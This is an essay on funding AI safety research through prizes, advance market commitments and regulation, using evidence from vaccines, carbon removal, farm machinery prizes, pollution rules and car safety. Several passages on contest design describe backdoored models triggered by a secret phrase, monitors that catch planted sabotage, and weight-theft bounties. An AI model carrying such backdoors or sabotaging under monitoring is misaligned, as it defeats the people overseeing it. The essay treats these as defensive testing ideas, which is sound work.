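In practice, the prize usually has to be larger. A team that dislikes risk will want to do better than break even on average if it has a 90% chance of losing $1 million. A team without savings has to find investors. If the work takes three years and investors want an average return of 15% a year, the prize has to be about $15.2 million. Competition also raises the prize needed. If five teams each have an independent 10% chance of success and only one can collect, each team's chance of being paid falls to about 8.2%, and the prize has to be $12.2 million even without investors.

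A prize like this costs the sponsor as much on average as grants would. With five teams, there is a 41% chance that at least one succeeds, so a sponsor offering $12.2 million expects to pay $5 million, the same as giving each team a $1 million grant.

A prize, like a grant paid partly on results, can discourage weak teams from entering. Suppose ten teams look equally good to a funder, but two have a 40% chance of success and the other eight have a 1% chance. If the funder picks two teams at random and gives each $1 million, the chance that at least one succeeds is 17%. A prize of a little over $3.1 million would attract only the two strong teams, because a weak team could expect to win about $31,000 at most. The chance of success would rise to 64%, and the funder would still pay $2 million on average.

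This works only if teams have a realistic idea of their own chances. A funder that could identify the two strong teams would get the same 64% chance by giving them grants, and wouldn't need to compensate them for risk.

Researchers also have to trust the sponsor to pay. In 1714, the British government offered £20,000 for an instrument to measure longitude at sea. John Harrison solved the problem during the 1750s after decades of work, but had to wait until 1773 for partial payment because of a dispute over the conditions (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2011, *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*). Economists call this risk hold-up, where the buyer can refuse to pay the full value of the result once the inventor has spent the money.

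### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment fixes the payment before companies invest, which reduces the risk of hold-up, where buyers push the price down once the money has been spent. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, review the pilot programme, which paid for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. At the time, the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries every year.

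In 2007, five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an alliance that supports vaccination in low-income countries, ran the programme, which offered companies ten-year contracts:

1. A company promised to supply a certain number of doses a year at no more than $3.50 each.
2. In return, it secured a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its share of the 200 million doses that poor countries were expected to need each year.
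3. Donors paid out that share as a top-up on the company's first doses.
4. Once the top-up ran out, the company had to keep supplying the vaccine at or below the maximum price until the contract ended.

In 2010, the drug companies GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year. Each promise covered 15% of the expected need, so each company secured $225 million.

Linking the top-up to a promised number of doses gave companies a reason to build large factories. With a simple subsidy per dose, a single supplier could have built a small factory and still collected the whole fund, just more slowly.

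Some activists complained that $3.50 was more than the vaccine cost to make. Kremer and colleagues respond that offering too little is much worse than offering too much, because children go without the vaccine if companies refuse to take part. In one of their calculations, $3.50 was better than $2 if the lower price created even a 4% risk of refusal, though the exact figure depends on how else donors would have used the savings.

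By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were distributing the vaccine, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses, enough for more than 50 million children. The price later fell to $2.90. A third manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019, when $262 million of the fund was still uncommitted. Kremer and colleagues cite an estimate that the vaccines saved 700,000 lives.

Some of those lives would have been saved without the commitment. To estimate its effect on supply, Kremer and colleagues compared the programme with Gavi's purchases of rotavirus vaccine, which had no commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi countries caught up with the global rate almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had caught up as slowly as rotavirus, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised.

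This is reasonable evidence that the commitment increased supply, but it comes from comparing just two vaccines, which may have differed in other ways. Kremer and his co-authors also helped design the programme. *Unjournal Evals*, an outside evaluation of their paper, suggests checking how robust the estimates are.

The effect on research is harder to show because the companies had already done most of it. A vaccine for the strains common in rich countries already existed, and vaccines for those common in poor countries were in late-stage trials. Kremer and colleagues say they do not know whether or when companies would have finished developing them without the commitment. The Serum Institute's later vaccine might be a better example of research the programme encouraged, but it also received substantial push funding.

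In Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022), *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, the best design for a purchase commitment depends heavily on how close the product is to completion. Reserving money for later manufacturers can keep prices down and protect supply, but it reduces the reward for inventing the first product. Politicians may favour nearly finished products because they want results before they leave office and because the makers of such products lobby harder.

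### Does a larger market lead to more research?

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, Finkelstein (2004) found stronger evidence that companies do more research when they expect a larger reward. She studied three US policies that made vaccines against six diseases more profitable. One recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, another made flu vaccination free for people on Medicare, and the third protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. The policies were meant to increase the use of existing vaccines, so the extra research was a side effect.

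Finkelstein compared clinical trials (tests in people) for these diseases with trials for diseases the policies did not affect. The policies were associated with a 2.5-fold increase in new trials. Each extra $1 of expected annual sales led to about 6 cents more investment a year. If the same ratio held elsewhere, a promise to buy $100 million of a product each year would lead to about $6 million a year of research investment. A $100 million grant would pay for far more research, but the purchase guarantee would also deliver the product.

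She found no effect on animal tests or patents, which come earlier in development. Her data on early research were less reliable than her data on clinical trials, so she may have missed an effect. Still, the results suggest that a larger market does more to get existing ideas tested than to produce new ones. For most of the diseases, she also judged the extra research socially wasteful because new vaccines would mainly take sales from existing ones. In one case, however, the benefits of the extra research exceeded those of the extra vaccinations.

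An AI safety funder should expect a purchase guarantee to work best for a technique that researchers have demonstrated but nobody has yet turned into a reliable product. *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation* (Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim, 2025) reviews the pneumococcal vaccine programme and Operation Warp Speed, the US programme for Covid-19 vaccines. It finds that such commitments show strong promise but need other measures alongside them.

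### Buying carbon removal in advance

Frontier is a purchase commitment for a less mature technology, the permanent removal of carbon dioxide from the air. Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey launched it in 2022 with $925 million, according to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*. Under its main contracts, Frontier buyers pay an agreed price for each ton only after a supplier delivers it. Frontier also offers research grants and pays some young companies in advance.

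By October 2026, Frontier buyers had contracted to spend $679 million on removing 1.84 million tons of carbon dioxide, or about $370 a ton, according to Frontier's *Progress*. Suppliers had delivered about 5% of that (91,837 tons), nearly 70% of it since November 2025. Frontier's *Annual update 2025* (2026) attributes late and short deliveries to unreliable hardware, slow verification and waits for carbon dioxide storage. It also reports that suppliers began building facilities in 2025 that should remove another 1.4 million tons a year.

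The buyers mostly pay on delivery, so delays cost them little. They seem satisfied enough to continue. In June 2026, companies including Google and Anthropic committed another $915 million, according to Frontier's *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026). Frontier plans to concentrate this money on 10 to 15 larger contracts.

It is hard to tell how much of this progress Frontier caused. Frontier's *Annual update 2024* (2025) reports that its buyers were the first customers for 26 of the 33 companies they had paid in advance, which suggests that Frontier helped some of them get started. But other buyers are now larger. DecarbonFuse's *Carbon removal posts record Q1 in 2026* (2026) reports that buyers across the market contracted for 2.3 million tonnes in three months, more than Frontier had in over four years. Microsoft alone bought 1 million of those tonnes.

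Frontier started buying carbon removal before the methods for measuring it were ready. In 2022, permanent removal had no independent registries or protocols. Frontier's *Accelerating research and innovation for high-potential carbon removal approaches* says companies delivered the first verified tons from complex open systems, such as oceans and farm soils, in 2025. An AI safety funder could also start before its tests are perfect, but carbon removal had an obvious unit to count, the ton. A commenter on *[Linkpost] How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* says a group is considering a commitment to buy "AI safety credits". The group would have to decide what one credit measures.

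### A century of farm machinery prizes

Brunt and colleagues studied prizes that the Royal Agricultural Society of England awarded for farm machinery between 1839 and 1939. Inventors submitted 15,032 entries, and the society made 1,986 awards. It normally announced the categories a year in advance, then tested the machines. Judges ran harvesters on working farms and measured the force needed to pull each plough.

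The judges withheld prizes when nothing was good enough. In 1877, the society offered a gold medal for a machine that could bind sheaves of grain, but none of the entries worked well enough in a field trial. The society kept the competition open and awarded the medal the next year to an improved machine by the American inventor Cyrus McCormick.

Prizes tend to go to fields where inventors are already making progress, which can make them look more effective than they are. Brunt and colleagues therefore focused on 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. An extra medal in a category was associated with about 8% more patents that year, and a gold medal with 12–16% more. Doubling the prize money was associated with less than 1% more. Over the whole century, they found no clear effect on patents.

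Medals probably mattered more than money because they helped inventors sell their machines. On average, cash prizes covered only about a third of the price of one machine. The commercial value of winning may also explain why 26 teams together spent more than $100 million competing for the $10 million X-Prize for suborbital spaceflight. AI safety researchers often have nothing to sell after winning, so a safety prize may need to lead to jobs, grants or standing in the field.

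Brunt and colleagues could not rule out that inventors patented more of their ideas to protect them at the shows, or delayed inventions until the right prize was offered. Inventors may also have switched from other kinds of machinery. The 2011 working paper concluded that such switching could not explain the increase, but the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), attributes part of the increase to it.

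### AI safety prizes so far

A good AI safety prize has to meet four conditions. Judges must be able to check whether an entry succeeded, and researchers must trust the sponsor to pay. The prize should be hard to win without doing what the sponsor wanted, and should not reward making AI more capable. Most of the prizes described below relied on judges' opinions rather than a test.

The AI Alignment Prize ran for four rounds between 2017 and 2019. According to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, it paid $15,000, $15,000, $10,000 and $20,000 in successive rounds, while entries fell from 40 to 37, 12 and 10. The last round paid the most and drew the fewest entries. The first round paid an average of $375 per entry, which is poor compensation for weeks of work. Low prestige and the time needed to run the contest both limited it. The organisers paid as promised, but their goal of better alignment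 research was too broad to check objectively, and useful alignment work can also help capability research.

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, ran a larger contest in early 2022 on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting an AI system to truthfully report information it has even when people cannot check it. For example, a system guarding a vault might have detected that a thief tampered with the cameras, although the footage looks normal. The contest drew 197 proposals. The center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000.

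In Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed ways to train an honest system, and the organisers looked for counterexamples, or cases where a proposal would fail. Later entries had to deal with every counterexample already posted, which made it harder to win by repeating a known mistake. But a proposal can handle every known counterexample and still be wrong, and the center kept the final decision at its own discretion.

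The ELK contest attracted people cheaply. The first round evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people and gave $70,000 to eight of them, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant fund, received about four times as many applications as the contest received proposals, but it had more than a hundred times as much money. The ELK prizes paid for ideas rather than long projects. They did not produce a solution, and the center later described a related open problem as central to its approach.

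The Inverse Scaling Prize had a more objective target. Larger language models usually perform better, and the contest asked for tasks on which they perform worse. According to *Inverse Scaling* (2023), sponsors offered up to $250,000, including a $100,000 grand prize. Entrants submitted a set of test questions, an explanation of why the task mattered and results from GPT-3 models of different sizes. Judges could check the results by running the models, but they had to decide for themselves which tasks were important.

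*Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that performance on six of eleven prizewinning tasks started improving again in large enough models. Giving the model one worked example removed the steady decline on all the tasks. A sponsor could avoid fully rewarding temporary problems by paying part of the prize only if the problem persists in the next generation of models. The contest also had some value for improving capabilities, because it showed developers where their models failed.

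Essay contests are much harder to judge objectively. Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* lists two first prizes of $50,000 for essays about AI. One winning essay argued that financial markets do not expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another that evolution provides no evidence for one theory of how AI could suddenly become dangerous. A funder can reasonably pay for arguments that might change its mind, but the contest shows only which arguments impressed the judges.

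Funders have also started rewarding finished work. In *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*, Harms (2026) announced $48,000 in prizes for research on corrigibility, the tendency of an AI system to accept correction. He had awarded $27,000 in July and planned to award more than $60,000 in December. Harms says the choices reflect only his own perspective. The prizes could have prompted the work only if researchers expected them. He hopes they will become regular, predictable and large enough for people to plan around.

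### What could an AI safety funder buy?

The table rates some current ideas against the four conditions. These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried most of the ideas on a large scale.

| What would earn the money | Can judges check it? | Would the sponsor pay? | How could someone game it? | Would it reward capability gains? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A proof that software has a stated safety property | Yes, by computer | Yes, with money set aside | Prove something too narrow to matter | Rarely |
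| Finding flaws planted in a model | Yes, the sponsor knows the answers | Yes, with money set aside | Learn how the sponsor plants flaws | Rarely |
| A monitor that catches an AI system's planted sabotage | Yes, in the test | Yes, with money set aside | Flag everything as sabotage | Somewhat, unless entrants all use the same model |
| A device that stops a data centre from training new models | Largely, by trying to break it | Yes, with a binding purchase contract | Build for the test rather than real attacks | No |
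| A safety technique that companies adopt | Only with access to the companies | Doubtful if companies decide | Copy the idea without admitting it | Often |
| A solution to alignment as a whole | No, experts would have to vote | Doubtful, they might never agree | Persuade the judges | Possibly |

One proposal would pay inventors when companies adopt their techniques. For example, five AI companies might each promise $2 million, which a company would pay if it used a technique in an advanced system for at least three months without any apparent safety problem. Three months is too short to reveal whether the technique prevents rare disasters. Even if the technique does nothing, a system with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year has a 99.7% chance of getting through three months without one.

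This arrangement also discourages companies from adopting safety techniques, because adopting one would cost a company $2 million and ignoring it would cost nothing. A company could avoid the payment by using a slightly different version or claiming that its own staff had already thought of the idea. Companies would also have more reason to choose techniques that improve their products. A better arrangement would have companies pay into an independent fund in advance, with no refund if they adopt nothing, and let outside evaluators decide who gets the money.

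A price top-up could make adoption cheaper. Suppose a tool for auditing AI models costs $500,000 a year to supply, but a developer would pay only $150,000 for it. Donors could promise to pay the other $350,000 for each of the first 20 customers, or up to $7 million a year. The developer's payment would help show that the tool was useful, just as countries' contributions can help show that a vaccine is useful. But developers might prefer a tool that finds few embarrassing problems, so donors should also require it to pass an independent test.

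Proof-checking software can verify every step of a mathematical proof, which leaves little room for disputes about whether someone has earned a prize. A sponsor might pay for a proof that a program controlling access to a model never lets an unauthorised user in. But the software checks only whether the proof establishes the statement it is given. The program could satisfy that statement and still be unsafe if an attacker can steal a password. The sponsor would need experts to write the statement carefully and look for loopholes before announcing the prize.

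A sponsor can train a model to misbehave when it sees a secret phrase, then pay whoever works out the phrase. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a contest of this kind with about $50,000 in prizes. A larger contest could also include harmless models, so that nobody could win by reporting a flaw in every model. If the sponsor gave entrants 20 models and tossed a coin for each one to decide whether to plant a flaw, someone who guessed would have about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting at least 18 right. Even with 197 guessers, the number of ELK proposals, there would be only about a 4% chance that any of them reached that score.

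A method that finds planted flaws may miss those that arise naturally in training. It would help to have several independent teams plant the flaws and to keep some types secret until the final test. A contest to catch sabotage could work similarly, with every entrant building a monitor from the same weak model and amount of compute.

A sponsor can pay for each confirmed way of stealing a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or for a tool that stops such attacks, because testers can usually show whether an attack works. The sponsor should keep successful attacks private until developers fix the weakness, and limit payments for near-identical discoveries.

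Purchase guarantees suit physical security devices better than one-off prizes, because a working prototype is of little use until somebody manufactures it. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose scenario Gan used, has argued for modifying data centres so they can run existing models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy the first 10,000 devices that withstood attacks by independent testers. As with the vaccine, linking payments to production capacity would stop a supplier from building a tiny factory and collecting the money slowly. But data centre owners would have little reason to install the devices unless a law or agreement required it.

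Research still needs grants when nobody can specify the desired result in advance. A theory of how AI systems form goals might prove valuable in a way that no prize announcement could have described, and policy work has no agreed test of success. A multibillion-dollar prize for solving alignment would reward neither until the whole problem was solved, and smaller groups would run out of money long before then. Funders could support this research with grants and add retrospective prizes for results that turn out to be useful.

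## Have rules and taxes changed what firms invent in other industries?

Rules and taxes have changed what firms invent in other industries, and the effect can be large. When fuel prices rise, companies patent more technology for electric and hybrid cars and less for combustion engines. Firms in Europe's carbon market have invented more low-carbon technology than similar firms outside it. Fixed standards have had more mixed results, because some gave firms no reason to do better than the minimum.

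### A model of clean and dirty research

*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that can use a clean input, such as solar power, or a dirty one, such as coal. Scientists try to improve whichever technology they expect to earn them more profit. A scientist who succeeds makes one machine better by a fixed percentage and earns the profit on it until the patent runs out.

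The less advanced technology's output is scarcer, so it sells at a higher price. But the leading technology has a larger market, and a 10% improvement to a good machine is worth more than a 10% improvement to a poor one. If customers can easily switch between the two inputs, these advantages outweigh the higher price. Past success with the dirty technology then makes it more profitable to improve, so its lead keeps growing, which economists call path dependence. Without intervention, researchers in the model keep improving the dirty technology until the environment collapses.

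A government can change the scientists' choice by taxing the dirty input or subsidising clean research. In simplified form,

clean profit / dirty profit = (1 + *q*) × (1 + *t*)ᵉ × (*C* / *D*)ᵏ

*C* and *D* are the productivity of the clean and dirty technologies, *q* is the subsidy and *t* is the tax. The exponent *e* measures how easily customers can replace one input with the other, and *k* rises with *e*. If *e* is 3, one of the two values that Acemoglu and colleagues try, *k* is 4/3.

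Suppose the dirty technology is twice as productive as the clean one. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, because (1/2) to the power of 4/3 is about 0.4. Either a subsidy of about 152% or a tax of about 36% would make up the difference alone. With a 20% tax, a subsidy of about 46% would be enough.

The subsidy can be temporary. While it lasts, all the scientists work on the clean technology and the dirty one does not improve. Once the clean technology is ahead, they keep working on it without the subsidy because it is more profitable. This result depends partly on the assumption that the number of scientists is fixed, so that each one who moves to clean research leaves dirty research. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous (2022), in *Directed Technical Change and Environmental Economics*, warn that this assumption is not harmless.

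The best policy in the model uses both the tax and the subsidy, because they correct different problems. The tax makes polluters pay for the damage they do today. The subsidy pays clean inventors for the help their work gives later inventors, which the market doesn't reward. Dirty inventors also help their successors, but if the economy is going to abandon coal, most of the value of a better coal plant comes soon and goes to its inventor, whereas most of the value of a better solar panel comes later, from the better panels that follow it. Without the subsidy, the tax would have to be much higher, and in one simulation it would have to start 40 times higher.

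### Why waiting costs more

During a delay, scientists keep improving the dirty technology, so the clean one has further to catch up. The table continues the example above and compares acting now with acting in ten years, assuming, as Acemoglu and colleagues do, that whichever technology the scientists work on improves by 2% a year.

| | Act now | Act in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty technology's lead | 2 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |
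| Subsidy needed at the start, without a tax | 152% | 228% |
| Tax needed at the start, without a subsidy | 36% | 49% |
| Time for clean technology to catch up | 35 years | 45 years |
| Time at first to achieve one normal year's growth | 2.5 years | 3.2 years |

The last row shows Acemoglu and colleagues' measure of the short-run cost. The economy grows slowly during the switch because scientists are improving the input that it uses less. The longer the government waits, the longer this slow period lasts, and the delay also adds pollution.

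In their simulations, a ten-year delay can cost as much as losing 8.5% of consumption in every period. They reach that figure by assuming that clean and dirty energy are very close substitutes (*e* = 10) and that people value the future almost as much as the present. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous cite studies that put *e* between 2 and 3 for energy in general and above 3 for electricity. The cost of delay falls as *e* falls, so 8.5% is probably too high. But a temporary subsidy still works in the model as long as *e* is at least 1.5, and all of the cited estimates are higher than that.

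If the two inputs are complements, meaning that people need both together, research instead shifts towards whichever technology is behind, because its scarcity raises its price. A temporary subsidy then has no lasting effect.

AI safety could fit either case. A new way to build AI that is just as capable but easier to control would be a substitute for today's methods, and a temporary push might be enough to establish it. Safety work that developers must repeat for each new system, such as testing, is more like a complement. Developers will then do more of it without help if customers refuse to buy capable systems that fail too often, but they have no such reason to prevent a disaster that customers have never seen.

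### Fuel prices and car patents

Researchers can test the theory using fuel taxes, which make petrol cars more expensive to run, much as a carbon tax would. *Carbon taxes, path dependency and directed technical change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) studies how inventors in the car industry respond to fuel prices. The numbers below come from the 2012 working paper of the same title.

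The researchers collected the patents of 2,427 companies and 996 individuals. They counted only inventions patented in Europe, Japan and the United States, to leave out trivial ones. That gave 6,419 clean patents, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles, and 18,652 dirty ones, for combustion engines.

Fuel prices differ between countries mostly because of taxes, and companies sell in different countries. Aghion and colleagues therefore calculated a separate fuel price for each company, based on where it had taken out patents before 1986. A company with 20 patents in the US and 10 in Japan would get a price that was two-thirds American and one-third Japanese, ignoring an adjustment for the size of each economy. They compared how companies' patents changed from 1986 to 2005 as their fuel prices diverged. Because companies faced different prices in the same year, they could separate the effect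 of fuel prices from worldwide trends.

| If this is 10% higher | Clean patents | Dirty patents |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel price | about 10% more | about 6% fewer |
| The company's own past clean patents | about 3% more | more, but a weaker effect than past dirty patents |
| The company's own past dirty patents | about 1% more | about 6% more |

The second and third rows are evidence of path dependence. Companies also tended to produce more clean patents when their inventors worked in countries with many clean patents.

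The path dependence made change slow. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues that held fuel prices at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean car patents overtook the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% rise in fuel prices in 2006 brought the crossover forward to 2020. They describe these projections as a rough exploration rather than a forecast.

In the same data, neither government research subsidies nor emission regulations had a significant effect on clean patents. The subsidies were associated with more patents for fuel-efficient combustion engines, which is what most of the money was for. So they may have worked as intended, by encouraging improvements to the existing technology rather than its replacement.

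Better evidence that research subsidies can work comes from small companies. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous describe a 2017 study by Howell, who compared companies that narrowly qualified for US Department of Energy grants with companies that narrowly missed out. The winners patented more, and investors were more likely to back them. The effect was stronger for companies short of money. Howell found no measurable effect on coal and gas technology, probably because companies in that field could already raise enough money. The largest AI developers can also raise money easily, so a grant would probably change more at a small safety company.

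All these studies count patents, which are an imperfect measure because companies patent only a small share of their inventions and some patents are worth far more than others. But there is similar evidence from actual products. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins studied home appliances on sale between 1958 and 1993 and found that air conditioners became less efficient when energy was cheap in the 1960s and more efficient after the oil shocks of the 1970s.

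### Inside and outside the carbon market

Since 2005, power stations and heavy industry in the European Union have needed permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. Small plants are exempt. A steel plant, for example, needs permits only if it can produce more than 2.5 tonnes an hour. Two steel companies of the same size can therefore face different rules if one owns a single large plant and the other owns several small ones.

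Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) used these thresholds to compare firms inside and outside the market. They matched firms in the same country and industry with similar research resources and numbers of past patents, then compared how their patenting changed after 2005. Dechezleprêtre and Hémous report that the market raised low-carbon patenting by 30% among the matched firms. *Green Innovation and Climate Policies* (Hémous, 2024) gives the effect as 10%, the original article's upper estimate for regulated firms in general.

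Even the higher figure is modest for the economy as a whole, because regulated firms produce only a small part of Europe's low-carbon patents. Calel and Dechezleprêtre estimate that the market increased the total by about 1%. The largest AI developers, by contrast, do much of the relevant safety research, so a rule that applied only to them would cover a larger share of it.

The 1987 Montreal agreement to gradually phase out CFCs, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, had a much larger effect. Dugoua compared patents for CFC substitutes with patents for similar chemicals that the agreement did not affect. According to Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, she found that the agreement increased patents for substitutes by 400%. Governments were able to adopt the first version, which was fairly weak, before good substitutes existed. The new substitutes then made further cuts cheaper, and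 governments agreed to stricter limits.

### The kind of rule changes the kind of invention

The US rules on sulphur dioxide from coal plants are the best-known example. By the end of the 1970s, new plants had to have scrubbers, which remove the gas from a plant's smoke, and generally had to remove 90% of it. In 1990, Congress passed a law that instead gave plants tradable permits from 1995, so a plant that removed more could sell the permits it didn't need.

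*Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (Popp, 2003) uses patents and plant-level records to compare inventions from before and after the law. Inventors filed more scrubber patents before 1990, but those inventions made scrubbers cheaper to run without making them remove more sulphur. Before the law, a plant that already removed 90% of its sulphur gained nothing from removing 95%. Once plants could expect to sell the pollution allowances this saved, inventors started improving how much sulphur scrubbers removed.

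Judged by patent counts alone, the older rule would have looked better. A fixed AI safety standard could have the same effect as that rule. If a developer had to show that its model refused 90% of dangerous requests, it would look for the cheapest way to reach 90%. Paying more for each further improvement would give it a reason to go beyond 90%, but this would help only if the test measured something that mattered.

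Broad incentives favour inventions that are almost ready to sell. Johnstone, Haščič and Popp (2010), reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, found that general requirements to use renewable energy mainly encouraged patents in wind power, which was already close to competing with fossil fuels. Solar power was further behind and needed its own subsidies. A general reward for AI safety would probably go mostly to work that is close to a product, such as making chatbots more reliable, and leave out the research furthest from one.

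A partial solution can also draw research away from a better one. Hémous describes a model, built with Acemoglu, Aghion and Barrage, of the US shale gas boom. Gas pollutes less than coal, so cheaper gas lowers emissions from each unit of electricity. But it also makes fossil fuel research more profitable, and in the model, inventors move away from renewable energy. The boom can therefore harm the climate in the long run even though it helps in the short run.

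### Car safety

Some important safety inventions arrived before any law required them. Volvo made the three-point seat belt standard in 1959 and let its competitors use the design. US law did not require belts in new cars until nine years later, according to AI Frontiers. Ford had promoted safety in 1956 and offered belts for an extra $9, but this had not helped the company. Henry Ford II reportedly complained that his company was selling safety while Chevrolet was selling cars.

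The law did more to get safety features into every car than to get them invented. General Motors sold about 10,000 cars with airbags in the mid-1970s, then stopped offering them. In the 1980s, the US government told carmakers to install protection that worked without the passenger doing anything, and let them choose between airbags and automatic seat belts. Many chose the belts, which were cheaper and which passengers could often unfasten. Airbags became universal only after Congress specifically required them, starting with the 1998 model year.

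Early airbags also show the danger of designing for one test. The US test used an unbelted dummy the size of an average man. Airbags had to be powerful to stop it, and some killed children and small adults in minor crashes. The government later allowed gentler airbags and added tests with smaller dummies.

Published crash ratings put pressure on carmakers without forbidding anything. In 2012, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, began rating how well cars protected the driver when only the front corner hit an obstacle. Carmakers changed their designs and the ratings improved. In 2016, the institute ran the same crash on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. Only one would have earned a good rating. Some carmakers had strengthened only the side that the institute tested. They improved the other side after the institute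 began publishing ratings for it too.

Ratings work only if customers care about them. A study of the car industry by Aghion, Bénabou, Martin and Roulet, reviewed by Dechezleprêtre and Hémous, suggests that companies produced more clean inventions when their customers valued the environment more, especially in markets with strong competition. Over roughly a decade, rising environmental concern and competition together had the same effect on invention as a 40% increase in fuel prices.

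The history of car safety is weaker evidence than the patent studies because it has no comparison group. Cars might have become safer anyway as people grew richer. Still, this history suggests that an AI safety rating should include tests that developers cannot see in advance, and that the tests should change often.

### Early measures of success in cancer research

Patents give companies a reason to avoid research that takes a long time. In the US, a patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies usually file before they begin testing in people. A drug that takes 5 years to test therefore has up to 15 years of protected sales, while one that takes 15 years has at most 5. Investors who dislike waiting strengthen the incentive to avoid long research.

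*Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) looked for this effect in cancer research. A company that wants to sell a cancer drug usually has to show that the drug helps patients live longer. This can be quick for late-stage cancers, because many patients die within months, but it takes many years for early-stage cancers and even longer for drugs that prevent cancer.

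One study compared the number of clinical trials for different cancers at different stages. The longer patients usually survived, the fewer trials there were, and the pattern was stronger for trials funded by companies than for publicly funded ones. This could be because early-stage cancers are harder to treat with drugs, a possibility that blood cancers help to check. Regulators have long accepted earlier signs of success for blood cancers, such as changes in blood cells, so companies do not have to wait to see how long patients live. Among these cancers, longer survival was not associated with fewer trials.

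Budish and colleagues estimate that US patients diagnosed in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the shortage of long-term research. This total is less convincing than the comparison with blood cancers because it depends on how many useful drugs the missing trials would have produced, which nobody can observe.

AI safety has the same problem in a more extreme form. A method that prevents a catastrophe ten years from now earns nothing before then, and even afterwards nobody can be sure it worked. If regulators and funders accepted an early measure of whether a method works, such research could pay much sooner.

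But a bad early measure can be worse than none. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack patients drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. A large trial later found that two of the drugs did suppress irregular heartbeats, but patients who took either one died more often than those who took a placebo.

Medical researchers can find such mistakes by tracking which patients die, but AI researchers have no record of past catastrophes to check a safety benchmark against. They can check it against smaller failures or planted flaws, but this assumes that the rare and dangerous failures look similar.

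### Rules that failed, and Porter's claim

Some rules have held technology back, as the US government's preference for "proven" nuclear reactors did. The early sulphur rules were stricter for new power plants than for old ones, which gave owners a reason to keep old, dirty plants running.

Other rules have raised costs without prompting enough invention to make up for them. Greenstone, List and Syverson (2012) studied US factories between 1972 and 1993, when counties with dirty air had to regulate polluters more strictly than other counties. They estimate that the stricter rules lowered productivity at polluting factories by about 4.8%, meaning the factories used more labour, equipment and materials to make the same amount. Productivity figures leave out the benefits of cleaner air, so this loss does not mean the rules were a mistake.

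Rules can also move activity abroad. Rema Hanna (2010) found that stricter air pollution rules led affected US multinationals to increase their foreign output by about 9%. Hémous explains how this could change research too. Suppose one country taxes carbon and another does not. Polluting industries move to the country without the tax, which then has a larger market for dirty technology and invents more of it. Clean technology in the first country has fewer customers. In Hémous's model, worldwide emissions can even rise. This is a theoretical possibility rather than a measured result, and it becomes less likely if clean inventions spread between countries. Hémous proposes combining subsidies for clean technology with a tax on trade.

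Governments can avoid some of this by regulating what companies sell in a country instead of what they make there. AI Frontiers argues that US tax incentives for energy-efficient products led Korean, Japanese and Chinese manufacturers to redesign what they sold, though it gives no measurements. In a study of wind power patents, Dechezleprêtre and Glachant found that a policy at home had 12 times the effect of the same policy abroad, but that foreign policies had a larger total effect because the foreign market was so much larger.

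In 1991, the business scholar Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules could pay for themselves by forcing companies to notice waste and invent better ways of working. He and Claas van der Linde developed the argument in 1995 with examples of companies that had cut pollution and saved money.

Palmer, Oates and Portney replied the same year that companies do not usually need a law to make them do something profitable. They argued that a few examples of savings did not show what happens at a typical company, and that the known savings were tiny compared with what US companies spent on complying with environmental rules. Porter's defenders can answer that managers overlook opportunities, and that no company wants to pay alone for an invention whose benefits may go to competitors.

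Part of the disagreement is about which claim to test. The weaker claim is that rules lead to more invention of some kind, and the fuel price and carbon market studies support it well. The stronger claim is that rules leave companies better off, which the factory study contradicts on average. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that US industries that spent more on complying with pollution rules later spent more on research, but there was little sign that they produced more patents. The factory study did find some exceptions in Porter's favour, such as rules on carbon monoxide, which seemed to raise productivity at oil refineries.

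AI safety rules that prevent enough harm are worthwhile even if the stronger claim is false and the rules cost developers money. But a government that promises companies they will profit from such rules will probably disappoint many of them.

### How AI is different

The most successful policies put a price on something measurable, such as litres of fuel or the sulphur in a power plant's smoke. Nobody can measure how much catastrophic risk an AI developer creates in a year. Computing power is easy to measure, but a price on it would also fall on safety research, and two models trained with the same amount may not be equally dangerous.

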